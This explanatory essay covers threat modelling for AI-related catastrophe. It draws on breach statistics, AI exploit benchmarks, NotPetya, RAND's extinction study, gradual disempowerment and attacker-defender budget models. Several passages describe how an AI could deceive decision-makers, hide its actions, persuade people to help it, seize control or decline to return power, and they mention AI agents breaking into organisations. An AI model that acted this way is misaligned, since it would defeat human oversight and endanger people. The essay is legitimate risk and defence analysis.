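A breach ten times as large was therefore only about five times as rare (10^0.7 ≈ 5), so the biggest breaches accounted for most of the lost records. In a long list of losses that follow this pattern, the total averages about 3.3 times the largest loss.

New records also tend to beat old ones by a wide margin. Under the formula, a breach that exceeds the largest so far has a 62 per cent chance of being more than twice as large and a 20 per cent chance of being more than ten times as large. An institution that prepares for the worst event in its files may therefore be badly underprepared.

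The exact figures depend on the choice of curve. In 2016, Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found that a lognormal curve described breach sizes well. That curve is also heavy-tailed, but its extreme values become rare more quickly than a power law's. Lost records are also an imperfect measure of harm, because they don't capture harms such as blackouts or epidemics. These studies are a good reason not to plan around the average breach, but they can't provide the probability of a catastrophe. A threat model should include the damage each route could do in a very bad year as well as in a typical one.

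### Abilities that change faster than reports appear

Verizon's 2026 report appeared in May, but CGTN's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026) notes that the report does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software.

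Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits known flaws.

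The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

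ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking in July, allows comparisons with later models. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models two hours per task, with the targets' usual protections switched off. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) quotes the latest result, which is for a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security research.

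| Source, 2026 | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, May | Claude Opus 4.6: 1.7% | Claude Mythos Preview: 17.5% |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% |
| Bot Mutiny, November | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 32.1% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% |

Comparing scores within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5 scored about 26 per cent, twice its score in the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 per cent, higher than the table's score for its successor. The testing conditions had presumably changed. ExploitGym's designers also told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow a full exploit, so the top score is closer to the maximum than it looks.

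Other tests show that well-defended systems can still resist these models some of the time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (2026) reports that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, although Astra had broken out of a hardened browser in another test.

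In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, rather than in a program. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model improved the best known attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack. The researcher who guided the model was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography.

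The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. If institutions had relied on that version, promptly patching other software and enforcing least privilege would not have repaired the signatures. But nobody had deployed HAWK, and its larger keys are still impractical to attack. Public review before adoption, an ordinary precaution, gave people time to find the problem. Human researchers had earlier broken another candidate, SIKE, with an hour of computing on a laptop, so the speed and low cost of the HAWK discovery are more novel than a candidate's failure.

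Growing abilities also change the result of the rule of three. A quiet year in the past should count for less if attackers were weaker then. One correction is to divide the danger in each past year by the danger expected next year, add up the results, and use the total in place of the number of years:

upper limit for next year ≈ 3 ÷ (sum of past danger ÷ next year's danger)

If the danger has been constant, 19 years without a catastrophe count as 19 and the limit is 0.16 catastrophes a year. If it has grown by 10 per cent a year, they count as 8.4 years and the limit is 0.36. If it has doubled every year, they count as one year and the limit is three. Nobody knows the growth rate, and it can't be estimated from ExploitGym scores, because a model may be much better at exploits without being much better at causing a catastrophe. A threat modeller should still try several rates, since even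 a long record without a catastrophe offers little reassurance if the danger is growing quickly.

### The failure of imagination before 9/11

The US commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 wrote in its 2004 report that "the most important failure was one of imagination". Past hijackers had usually wanted hostages, money or a flight to another country, so airlines trained crews to cooperate and let the authorities negotiate. This advice was sensible for most recorded cases, but it helped hijackers who intended to crash the planes.

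People had thought of such a plan before. The hijackers of an Air France plane in 1994 had apparently meant to crash it in Paris. Some US officials had considered that aircraft might be used as weapons, but they had not given the possibility enough weight to change how airlines prepared.

The new plan exploited ordinary gaps in security. The rules allowed passengers to carry short knives, and cockpit doors were easy to force. The CIA had known about two of the hijackers for well over a year before anyone put them on a watchlist in late August 2001. A screening system flagged about half of the 19 hijackers at the airport, but this affected only the handling of their checked luggage.

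Schneier's emphasis on poor coordination is therefore compatible with the commission's conclusion. Stronger cockpit doors might have stopped the attacks even if nobody had foreseen them, but airlines that didn't take suicide hijackings seriously had little reason to pay for the doors. Once the passengers of the fourth plane learned by phone that other hijacked planes had hit buildings, they fought back within minutes.

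The 9/11 Commission recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". Threat modelers could do this by asking, for each known weakness, how someone with a different aim, more patience or a thousand AI agents could exploit it.

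## Testing whether ordinary weaknesses are enough for a catastrophe

The 9/11 hijackers needed little more than short knives and weak cockpit doors to kill nearly 3,000 people. A stolen password usually leads to much smaller harm, such as a fake invoice or a leaked customer list. Whether ordinary weaknesses are enough for a catastrophe depends on what they give an attacker at each of the four stages: access, resources, harm and control. It also depends on the size of the catastrophe, because an attack can cost billions of dollars without threatening a whole society, let alone humanity's survival.

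### Access and resources

Breach records and most published takeover stories suggest that ordinary weaknesses are most useful for gaining access. A few targets are much harder to enter. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that nuclear forces are unlikely to put an AI in charge of their weapons, because they are cautious and afraid of hackers. In its scenario, the AI instead gets the weapons by first taking over the government that owns them.

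Attackers can also get many resources by exploiting ordinary weaknesses. Thieves steal money, fraudsters rent computers under false names, and North Korea's remote workers drew salaries for years. An attacker needs a new capability when the plan requires a very large secret project or a skill that money can't easily buy. Careless DNA suppliers, for example, can give a buyer material but not the laboratory experience to use it.

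### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The attackers had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes, and sent NotPetya to customers as an update. Once inside a network, the program spread by itself. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March, and it also copied passwords from the memory of infected computers to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could endanger patched ones. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

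After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk spent around ten days reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. It was lucky to recover so quickly. NotPetya had wiped almost every copy of the company's central directory of users and machines, but one copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. The White House estimated worldwide losses at about $10 billion.

NotPetya spread through ordinary weaknesses: a trusted supplier, late patching and exposed passwords. Its makers' abilities were within human experience. It caused $10 billion in losses, ten times the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's newer framework but far below the hundreds of billions in its older one. The losses equalled little more than an hour of world output, which was about $80 trillion in 2017, or roughly $9 billion an hour.

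CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers in 2024, but their owners could repair them because the update wasn't designed to destroy anything. An attacker who controlled such an update and used it to erase disks could do far more damage than the CrowdStrike crash or NotPetya did. NotPetya is only indirect evidence for this, since many of its victims had offices or partners in Ukraine, and companies without such ties mostly escaped.

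The damage could also become more physical as robots spread. Researchers at RAND warn that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. The researchers think existing security practices for such machines could reduce the risk if people apply them properly. Controlling the robots would still be harder than wiping computers, because the attacker would have to make them do something useful while their owners tried to switch them off.

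### The Minab strike

An attacker can use a weapon that an institution already has, and a serious accident can happen without an attacker. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

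Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September 2026 article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

If the press reports are right, ordinary failings were enough to kill more than 100 people, because the armed forces already had the missiles and the authority to fire them. But it is not clear that those deaths would have been avoided without AI. In 1999, without modern AI, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA relied on outdated maps and databases.

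AI could still make an old kind of mistake worse by leaving less time to learn from it. Suppose 1 per cent of the entries on a target list are wrong. At 50 strikes a day, the first mistake comes after about two days, and commanders can check the rest of the list before the next mistake. At 1,000 strikes a day, about ten mistakes happen on the first day.

Minab is weak evidence about much larger catastrophes, because the strike did not set off further harm by itself and nobody lost control of the armed forces. A similar mistake about nuclear weapons could be far worse. In 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on as real.

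### Keeping control

Neither NotPetya's makers nor the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept control of anything for long once the victims responded. Staying hidden is easier than surviving open opposition. An intruder can go undetected for months or years because of ordinary failures to notice it, but once discovered it has to deal with police, armies and rivals as well as security staff.

Dictators have controlled single countries for decades using informers, censorship and loyal police, so that degree of control requires no novel capability. But they have needed many people's cooperation, and none has ruled the whole world. An AI could outlive any dictator but would face the same opposition from other countries.

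An AI could gain great power without taking control from humans. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales points out that writers have concentrated on whether AI could seize vast power and largely neglected whether humans would then lose theirs. For example, an AI that secretly owned a bank would be powerful, but the bank's customers could still elect a government that regulated it.

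| Stage | What ordinary weaknesses can supply | Where something new is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Passwords, unpatched servers, trusted updates and excessive permissions | Getting into targets that have closed the easy ways in |
| Resources | Money, computers, helpers and goods from careless suppliers | Building a large industry in secret, or a weapon nobody knows how to make |
| Harm | Losses of at least $10 billion, or mass deaths where an institution already has the weapons | Killing everyone, or defeating the world's armed forces |
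| Control | Months or years in hiding, or rule over one country with human help | Lasting control of the world, or survival without people |

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

The right-hand column matters most if the feared outcome is extinction. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, examined only that outcome. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

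The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. It considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control without permission. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in total. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

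Vermeer considers a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but a difficult one to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 3,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion people, the attack would have to kill more than 99.99996 per cent. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

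A few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, whereas people could survive ordinary carbon emissions by moving as far as the poles. Industry already knows how to make such gases, and the amount needed is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year. To make 300 million tonnes in ten years, an AI would have to produce 30 million tonnes a year without inspectors, suppliers or neighbours stopping it.

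The Sociable quotes the report as calling the climate case "a true extinction threat" that might disprove the team's hypothesis, although the report did not make clear how AI would help cause it. The team also noted that methods could be combined. A disease might not have to kill as many people if the attacker then used nuclear weapons against the survivors, and a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

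The RAND team identified four requirements for extinction in these scenarios:

1. The AI has the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade people to help and can hide its actions for long enough.
4. It can keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone.

Ordinary weaknesses could help a great deal with the second and third requirements. Excessive permissions might give an AI access to a chemical plant, and deceived employees might run it. Hiding the plan throughout is much harder, and ordinary weaknesses contribute little to the fourth requirement. A human could supply the first requirement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that experts generally worry about people weaponising AI as well as about losing control of it.

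*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a more intelligent AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND's researchers could think of. The objection is fair, because the study covered only a small part of the possibilities. But the reply doesn't name another way to kill everyone, and one commenter asked for a concrete example.

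The reply's better argument is that an attacker can take control without killing nearly everyone first. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or about one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction, or order some people to kill others.

The comparison correctly separates defeat from extinction, but it makes defeat look too easy. The bombers were part of an invasion by a large army, and the Dutch had reason to fear that other cities would be bombed next. The occupation lasted only five years because other countries kept fighting. An AI would need an equally believable threat of force and would have to maintain that threat against the rest of the world.

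### Intelligence and power

An AI could not get most of the things on RAND's list by thinking alone. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the effects of AI depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. A brilliant engineer without money, permits or a workshop has very little such power.

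In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI's power are outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, a cleverer AI could design a better power station, but somebody would still have to pour the concrete and wait for it to set.

The American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Hardly anyone uses the word that way, so Patel concludes that it is a mistake to assume a very intelligent AI would automatically be very powerful.

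The best reply is that people often give power away. Stalin gained much of his power through a party post that let him appoint his supporters, not by outthinking every rival. Institutions could similarly put an AI in charge of hiring, purchasing or military planning. A more autonomous AI would keep more of that power. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in the paper *Control Inversion* that increasingly autonomous AI will absorb power instead of granting it to its users (cited in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*).

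Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay mostly in control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, summarises their view as being that a growing share of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI. The distinction between intelligence and power is a good reason to doubt that an isolated AI could take over the world. It is much less reassuring about an AI with wide access, because safety then depends on people checking the AI well, and institutions often fail at this.

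An AI that removed humans would still need electricity, cooling and spare parts. If 5 per cent of its computers failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would lose about 40 per cent of them in ten years (1 − 0.95^10), even with steady power. The power would probably fail much sooner. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that an AI confined to a few data centres would be vulnerable to airstrikes and sabotage, while people can live without electricity.

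For an AI that wants to survive, this is a serious obstacle to killing everyone, though it would shrink as robots took over maintenance.

### Adding up modest gains

Another argument is that ordinary weaknesses can do more damage when many copies of an AI exploit them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human experts take years to train and can't be copied, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run more copies of an AI. A fraud that earns $10 a day after costs is hardly worth a criminal's time, but a million AI copies each earning that much would make $3.65 billion a year.

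Such gains don't always add up. If all the copies use the same trick, a bank that learns to recognise it can block them all at once, and if they sell the same service, they push down its price. Some harms also have a threshold. For example, a million thefts of $10 would be a serious crime but would not overthrow a government.

Large numbers of attacks matter when they overload a shared defence. Suppose ransomware hits one hospital, and a team of specialists restores its systems in three days. If AI copies hit 1,000 hospitals at once and the country has only 50 such teams, each team has to repair 20 hospitals, and the last hospitals wait 60 days for their systems to be restored. The combined effect is a national emergency, even though each break-in is no worse than usual.

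The best reply is that defenders can copy their solutions too. If the first team writes a tool that cuts the repair to half a day, all 1,000 hospitals are working again within about ten days of getting it. Maersk's recovery from NotPetya suggests that a large organisation can rebuild quickly when it has money, outside help and one surviving backup. The argument from numbers is therefore strongest where everyone depends on the same few specialists or spare parts. It also assumes an attacker can coordinate a thousand attacks at once, which is a novel capability even if every hospital has an ordinary weakness.

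### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, a catastrophe in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because machines come to do what those systems used to need people for. It doesn't require anyone to break in or any AI to plot against humanity.

The argument starts with why these systems serve people reasonably well today. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting products. They also have influence because the systems need their work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of the country's income goes to workers. A government that depends on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep those people healthy, educated and fairly content. If it could fund itself by taxing AI companies instead, that reason would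 be weaker.

Companies would have strong incentives to make the change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, gives an example in its essay *Takeover Not Required*. Two investment firms have equally good AI traders, but one firm's staff study each recommendation before acting on it, while the other firm follows its AI blindly. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns much more. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more necessary.

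Rising incomes could hide workers' loss of economic influence. Suppose that a country's income is 100 units and workers receive 60. If AI raises the total to 1,000 while the workers' share falls to 8 per cent, they receive 80, a third more than before, but have far less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy until necessities cost twice as much, workers can afford fewer of them than before. The researchers call the extreme form, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, absolute disempowerment.

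The changes in different systems would reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies enriched by AI could spend some of their profits on persuading voters otherwise or changing the law. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and even lead to extinction, because people might no longer control the resources they need to live.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this story leaves out opposition. He notes that the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario always makes matters worse, as though people would not organise to prevent a disaster. New technologies have often provoked resistance, and fear of a change can itself alter what happens. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, for example, they withdraw their money and it does fail.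 Fear of AI might lead to strikes, bans or violent conflict before most institutions have handed over their functions.

Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility, but resistance could produce a safe outcome only if it came while people still had some leverage. A strike, for example, loses nearly all its power once the employer can run the factory without the strikers. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether serious opposition would come before people had lost most of their bargaining power.

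MIRI's essay is pessimistic about timing. It gives the example of a hospital that goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200 by using AI. Anyone who proposed removing the AI would then seem to be proposing 100 deaths a week. The essay also cites Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government considered turning off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead.

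Countries sometimes withdraw a useful technology quickly. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, even though airlines lost a great deal of money. But the crashes were sudden and obvious, and airlines had other planes. A slow loss of influence might not include any event that obvious, and an institution that had let its human experts go would have nothing to switch back to.

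Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), gives three reasons why such a handover could become irreversible. The first is that the AIs might not return the power. The other two don't involve an AI resisting humans: people might have lost the skills to use the power, and removing AI from so many decisions might be too costly and complicated.

Gradual disempowerment is therefore the strongest argument that ordinary weaknesses could lead even to the control stage. Institutions would grant the access themselves and fail to keep a way to reverse the decision. But the scenario still requires machines that do nearly all valuable work better or more cheaply than people, which would be a new capability. Without such machines, companies and governments would still need people, who could refuse to work or pay.

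Boudreaux points out that developers test new models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but have had no way to assess how the models affect people's ability to make their own decisions. A hospital could measure part of this by running a practice weekend without its AI each year. If the staff can no longer manage as they did the year before, the hospital has become more dependent on the AI without any attack.

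## Dividing a security budget between ordinary and novel routes

When a hospital makes its passwords harder to steal, some attackers give up and others bribe an employee instead. A budget based only on last year's incidents doesn't account for those who switch. To divide its money sensibly, the hospital needs at least a rough idea of how attackers choose a route and what they do when that route is blocked.

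### How an attacker chooses a route

A simple model assumes that the attacker works out the expected profit from every route and takes the most profitable one:

expected profit = pV − c

Here p is the chance of success, V is the prize's value to the attacker, and c is the cost of trying, including the risk of arrest. If no route is profitable, the attacker stays away.

In an invented example, the prize is worth 100. Using stolen credentials has a 0.5 chance of success and costs 1, recruiting an insider has a 0.4 chance and costs 10, and developing a novel exploit has a 0.3 chance and costs 25. Hardening a route cuts its chance of success to 0.1. The middle columns give the expected profit from each route.

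| Situation | Credentials | Insider | Exploit | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 49 | 30 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Credentials hardened | 9 | 30 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Credentials and insider route hardened | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Both hardened, and AI cuts the exploit's cost to 5 | 9 | 0 | 25 | 0.3 |

Hardening the credentials cuts that route's chance of success by four-fifths, but displacement undoes most of the gain, because the attacker turns to an insider and still succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Hardening only the insider route would have achieved nothing, because the attacker was not using it. The large improvement comes from hardening both routes.

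The cheaper exploit then triples the attacker's chance of success. The same fall in cost, to 5, would have changed nothing before the hardening, because the exploit's expected profit of 25 is less than the 49 from stolen credentials. Cheap exploits therefore matter most to institutions that have already closed the ordinary routes. The exploit becomes more profitable than the hardened login once its cost drops below 21.

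These figures are for a single attempt. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts on the hardened login has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). The expected profit after paying for all ten is 55, more than from one attempt on the original login. Real attempts are rarely independent, but AI makes it easy to keep trying new tricks.

As with suspicious DNA orders, it helps to penalise failed attempts. If each failure has a 50 per cent chance of shutting the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 18 per cent. Locking one account is not enough if the attacker can try another.

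### Rob Joyce on how state hackers work

According to this model, even a government that owns zero-days should leave them unused wherever a stolen password works. Rob Joyce, who then ran the elite hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), described much the same behaviour in a public talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016). The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) quotes Joyce as saying that state operations using zero-days are "not that common", because other ways into large company networks are "easier, less risky, and more productive".

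Joyce also described NSA teams that tested a network, reported its flaws and came back two years later. They tried the reported flaws first and found many still unfixed. An attacker with an old report would need to do almost no further research.

Schneier on Security's *Credential Stealing as an Attack Vector* (2016) agrees with Joyce and adds that stealing credentials carries less risk of discovery. It cites as an example the 2015 break-in at the US Office of Personnel Management, which it attributes to Chinese hackers.

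An intelligence agency has obvious reasons to play down its stock of secret exploits, so Joyce's account is not conclusive. It was also limited to company networks. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, used four zero-days against a site with no internet connection, which also fits the model because the target was valuable and the easy routes were closed.

Joyce, who has since left the NSA, now warns in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that any security plan that assumes attackers are short of talent and time is already out of date. Joyce expected adversaries to have abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview within 18 months of its announcement in April. Yet the advice to defenders in Joyce's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026), a summary of a talk given two weeks earlier, still begins with the basics. There, Joyce attributes AI's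 advantage more to scale and patience than to intelligence, because machines don't get tired of reading code.

A campaign that began on 31 August 2026 suggests how cheaper exploits affect attackers' choice of victims. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, report that one operator set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting. They compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools. The agents used a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download. Ezra and Zhang wrote for the newsletter of a16z, an investment firm with a financial interest in technology companies, but their count comes from GreyNoise, which monitors attacks on the internet.

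Hardly any school is worth developing an exploit for individually, but an exploit that costs 500 works out to less than 1.3 per school when used against 395 schools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) suggests that some organisations with old software and few security staff neglect security because they calculate that attackers won't bother with them. That may have been reasonable when every break-in took a skilled person's time.

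### The iterated weakest link

A defender can also learn from attacks. Böhme and Moore (2010) examined this in their iterated weakest link model. The defender faces 25 threats and can block each by paying for its defence. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest threat that is still open, provided it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender has only estimates, so the threat that looks cheapest to the defender may not be. After an attack, the defender can see which threat the attacker used and block it.

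In their example, an asset worth $1 million earns 5 per cent a round, and each attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each further one $1,000 more than the last. A defender who knows the exact costs blocks the 11 threats that cost an attacker $25,000 or less. The table compares a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more later.

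| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | Later additions allowed: defences bought at first | Later additions allowed: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Level 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| Level 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Level 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At level 1, the defender who waits suffers more attacks but gets a higher return on security spending, 52.8 per cent instead of 31.2, because more of the money goes on threats that attackers actually use. A breach therefore does not always mean that somebody managed security badly.

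Böhme and Moore's real-world example is British card fraud. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals moved faster than the banks had foreseen to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the physical card. The case supports both parts of the model, that attackers switch routes and that defenders are bad at predicting where they will go.

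Waiting makes sense in the example because the asset earns $50,000 a round, enough for the defender to make money even if attacked in every round. This is also why the defender with only one chance gives up defending when uncertainty is high. After a catastrophe, there may be no second round in which to buy the right defence. A laboratory can't wait for a dangerous virus to be stolen before choosing its defences, the way a company can wait to see which kind of fake invoice criminals prefer. Böhme and Moore also leave out harm to people outside the firm, and note that governments may have to step in for that reason.

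*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) compares the Gordon–Loeb model, a standard formula in which only the defender makes decisions, with a model in which the attacker also makes choices. When the attacker's choices are included, the best amount to spend is generally well above what the standard formula recommends. It can also jump as the system's starting weakness changes, so a small reassessment of risk may justify a large change in the budget.

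### Where the attacker-choice model fails

The value of success, V, can vary by route as well as by attacker. A spy may value an insider who stays in place for years, while an extortionist wants to lock files tonight. With both ordinary routes hardened, anyone who values the prize at more than 120 will prefer the novel exploit even at its original cost of 25, because 0.3V − 25 then exceeds 0.1V − 1. A person who wants to cause a catastrophe may value success far more than a thief does and care much less about the expense. Threat models for catastrophe should therefore give novel routes more weight than models for fraud do, at least where the ordinary routes are closed. Some attackers, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, do not weigh money or prison at all.

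Routes can also share steps. The SANS Internet Storm Center found that once the agents in the Hugging Face attack could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials, so it recommends credentials that expire quickly. Suppose the exploit's 0.3 chance of success is the product of a 0.6 chance of entering one machine and a 0.5 chance of finding a useful credential there. If short-lived credentials cut the chance of finding a useful one to 0.1, the route's chance of success falls to 0.06. Even with AI's lower cost of 5, the attacker's expected profit falls from 25 to 1. The ordinary measure therefore also protects the hospital against a novel route, a benefit that a model with separate routes would leave out.

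The defender's largest practical difficulty is guessing the attacker's costs. One way around this is to look for switching points. The hospital in the example only needs to know whether an exploit costs more or less than 21, not the exact cost.

Careful software development can reduce the defender's uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds such development to the iterated weakest link model as an investment that helps the defender learn more about its own flaws and makes attacks more expensive. A hospital that buys its software can get some of this benefit by asking suppliers for evidence of how they test it.

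### A budgeting procedure

Despite these failings, the model is good enough to organise a budget discussion, in six steps:

1. List the routes to each serious harm, and mark which steps are ordinary, novel or unspecified.
2. Estimate the chance of success, the prize and the cost for each route and each kind of attacker. Use ranges, and note the points at which the attacker would switch.
3. For each affordable combination of measures, find the attacker's next-best route. Rank the combinations by how far they lower the attacker's best expected profit per dollar.
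4. Check the chance of success and the likely damage on that next route.
5. Set aside part of the budget for routes that no record shows.
6. Repeat the exercise whenever capabilities change.

The third step ranks combinations of measures because a single measure can look worthless on its own. In the hospital example, now with the cheaper exploit, requiring a second proof of identity at login costs $20,000 and cuts the credential route's chance of success to 0.1. Staff controls cost $30,000 and do the same for the insider route, and isolating internet-facing software costs $40,000 and does the same for the exploit. Least privilege throughout the network costs $50,000 and cuts every route's chance of success by 60 per cent.

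| Measures | Cost | Attacker's best route | Expected profit | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Credentials | 49 | 0.5 |
| Login check | $20,000 | Insider | 30 | 0.4 |
| Login check and staff controls | $50,000 | Exploit | 25 | 0.3 |
| Least privilege | $50,000 | Credentials | 19 | 0.2 |
| Login check and least privilege | $70,000 | Exploit | 7 | 0.12 |
| Login check, staff controls and isolation | $90,000 | Credentials | 9 | 0.1 |

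The login check gives the largest fall in profit per dollar. But if the hospital has $50,000 and buys the login check first, it can't afford least privilege. It buys staff controls instead, which leaves a 0.3 chance of a successful attack. Least privilege alone would have reduced that chance to 0.2. With $70,000, the hospital can buy both the login check and least privilege.

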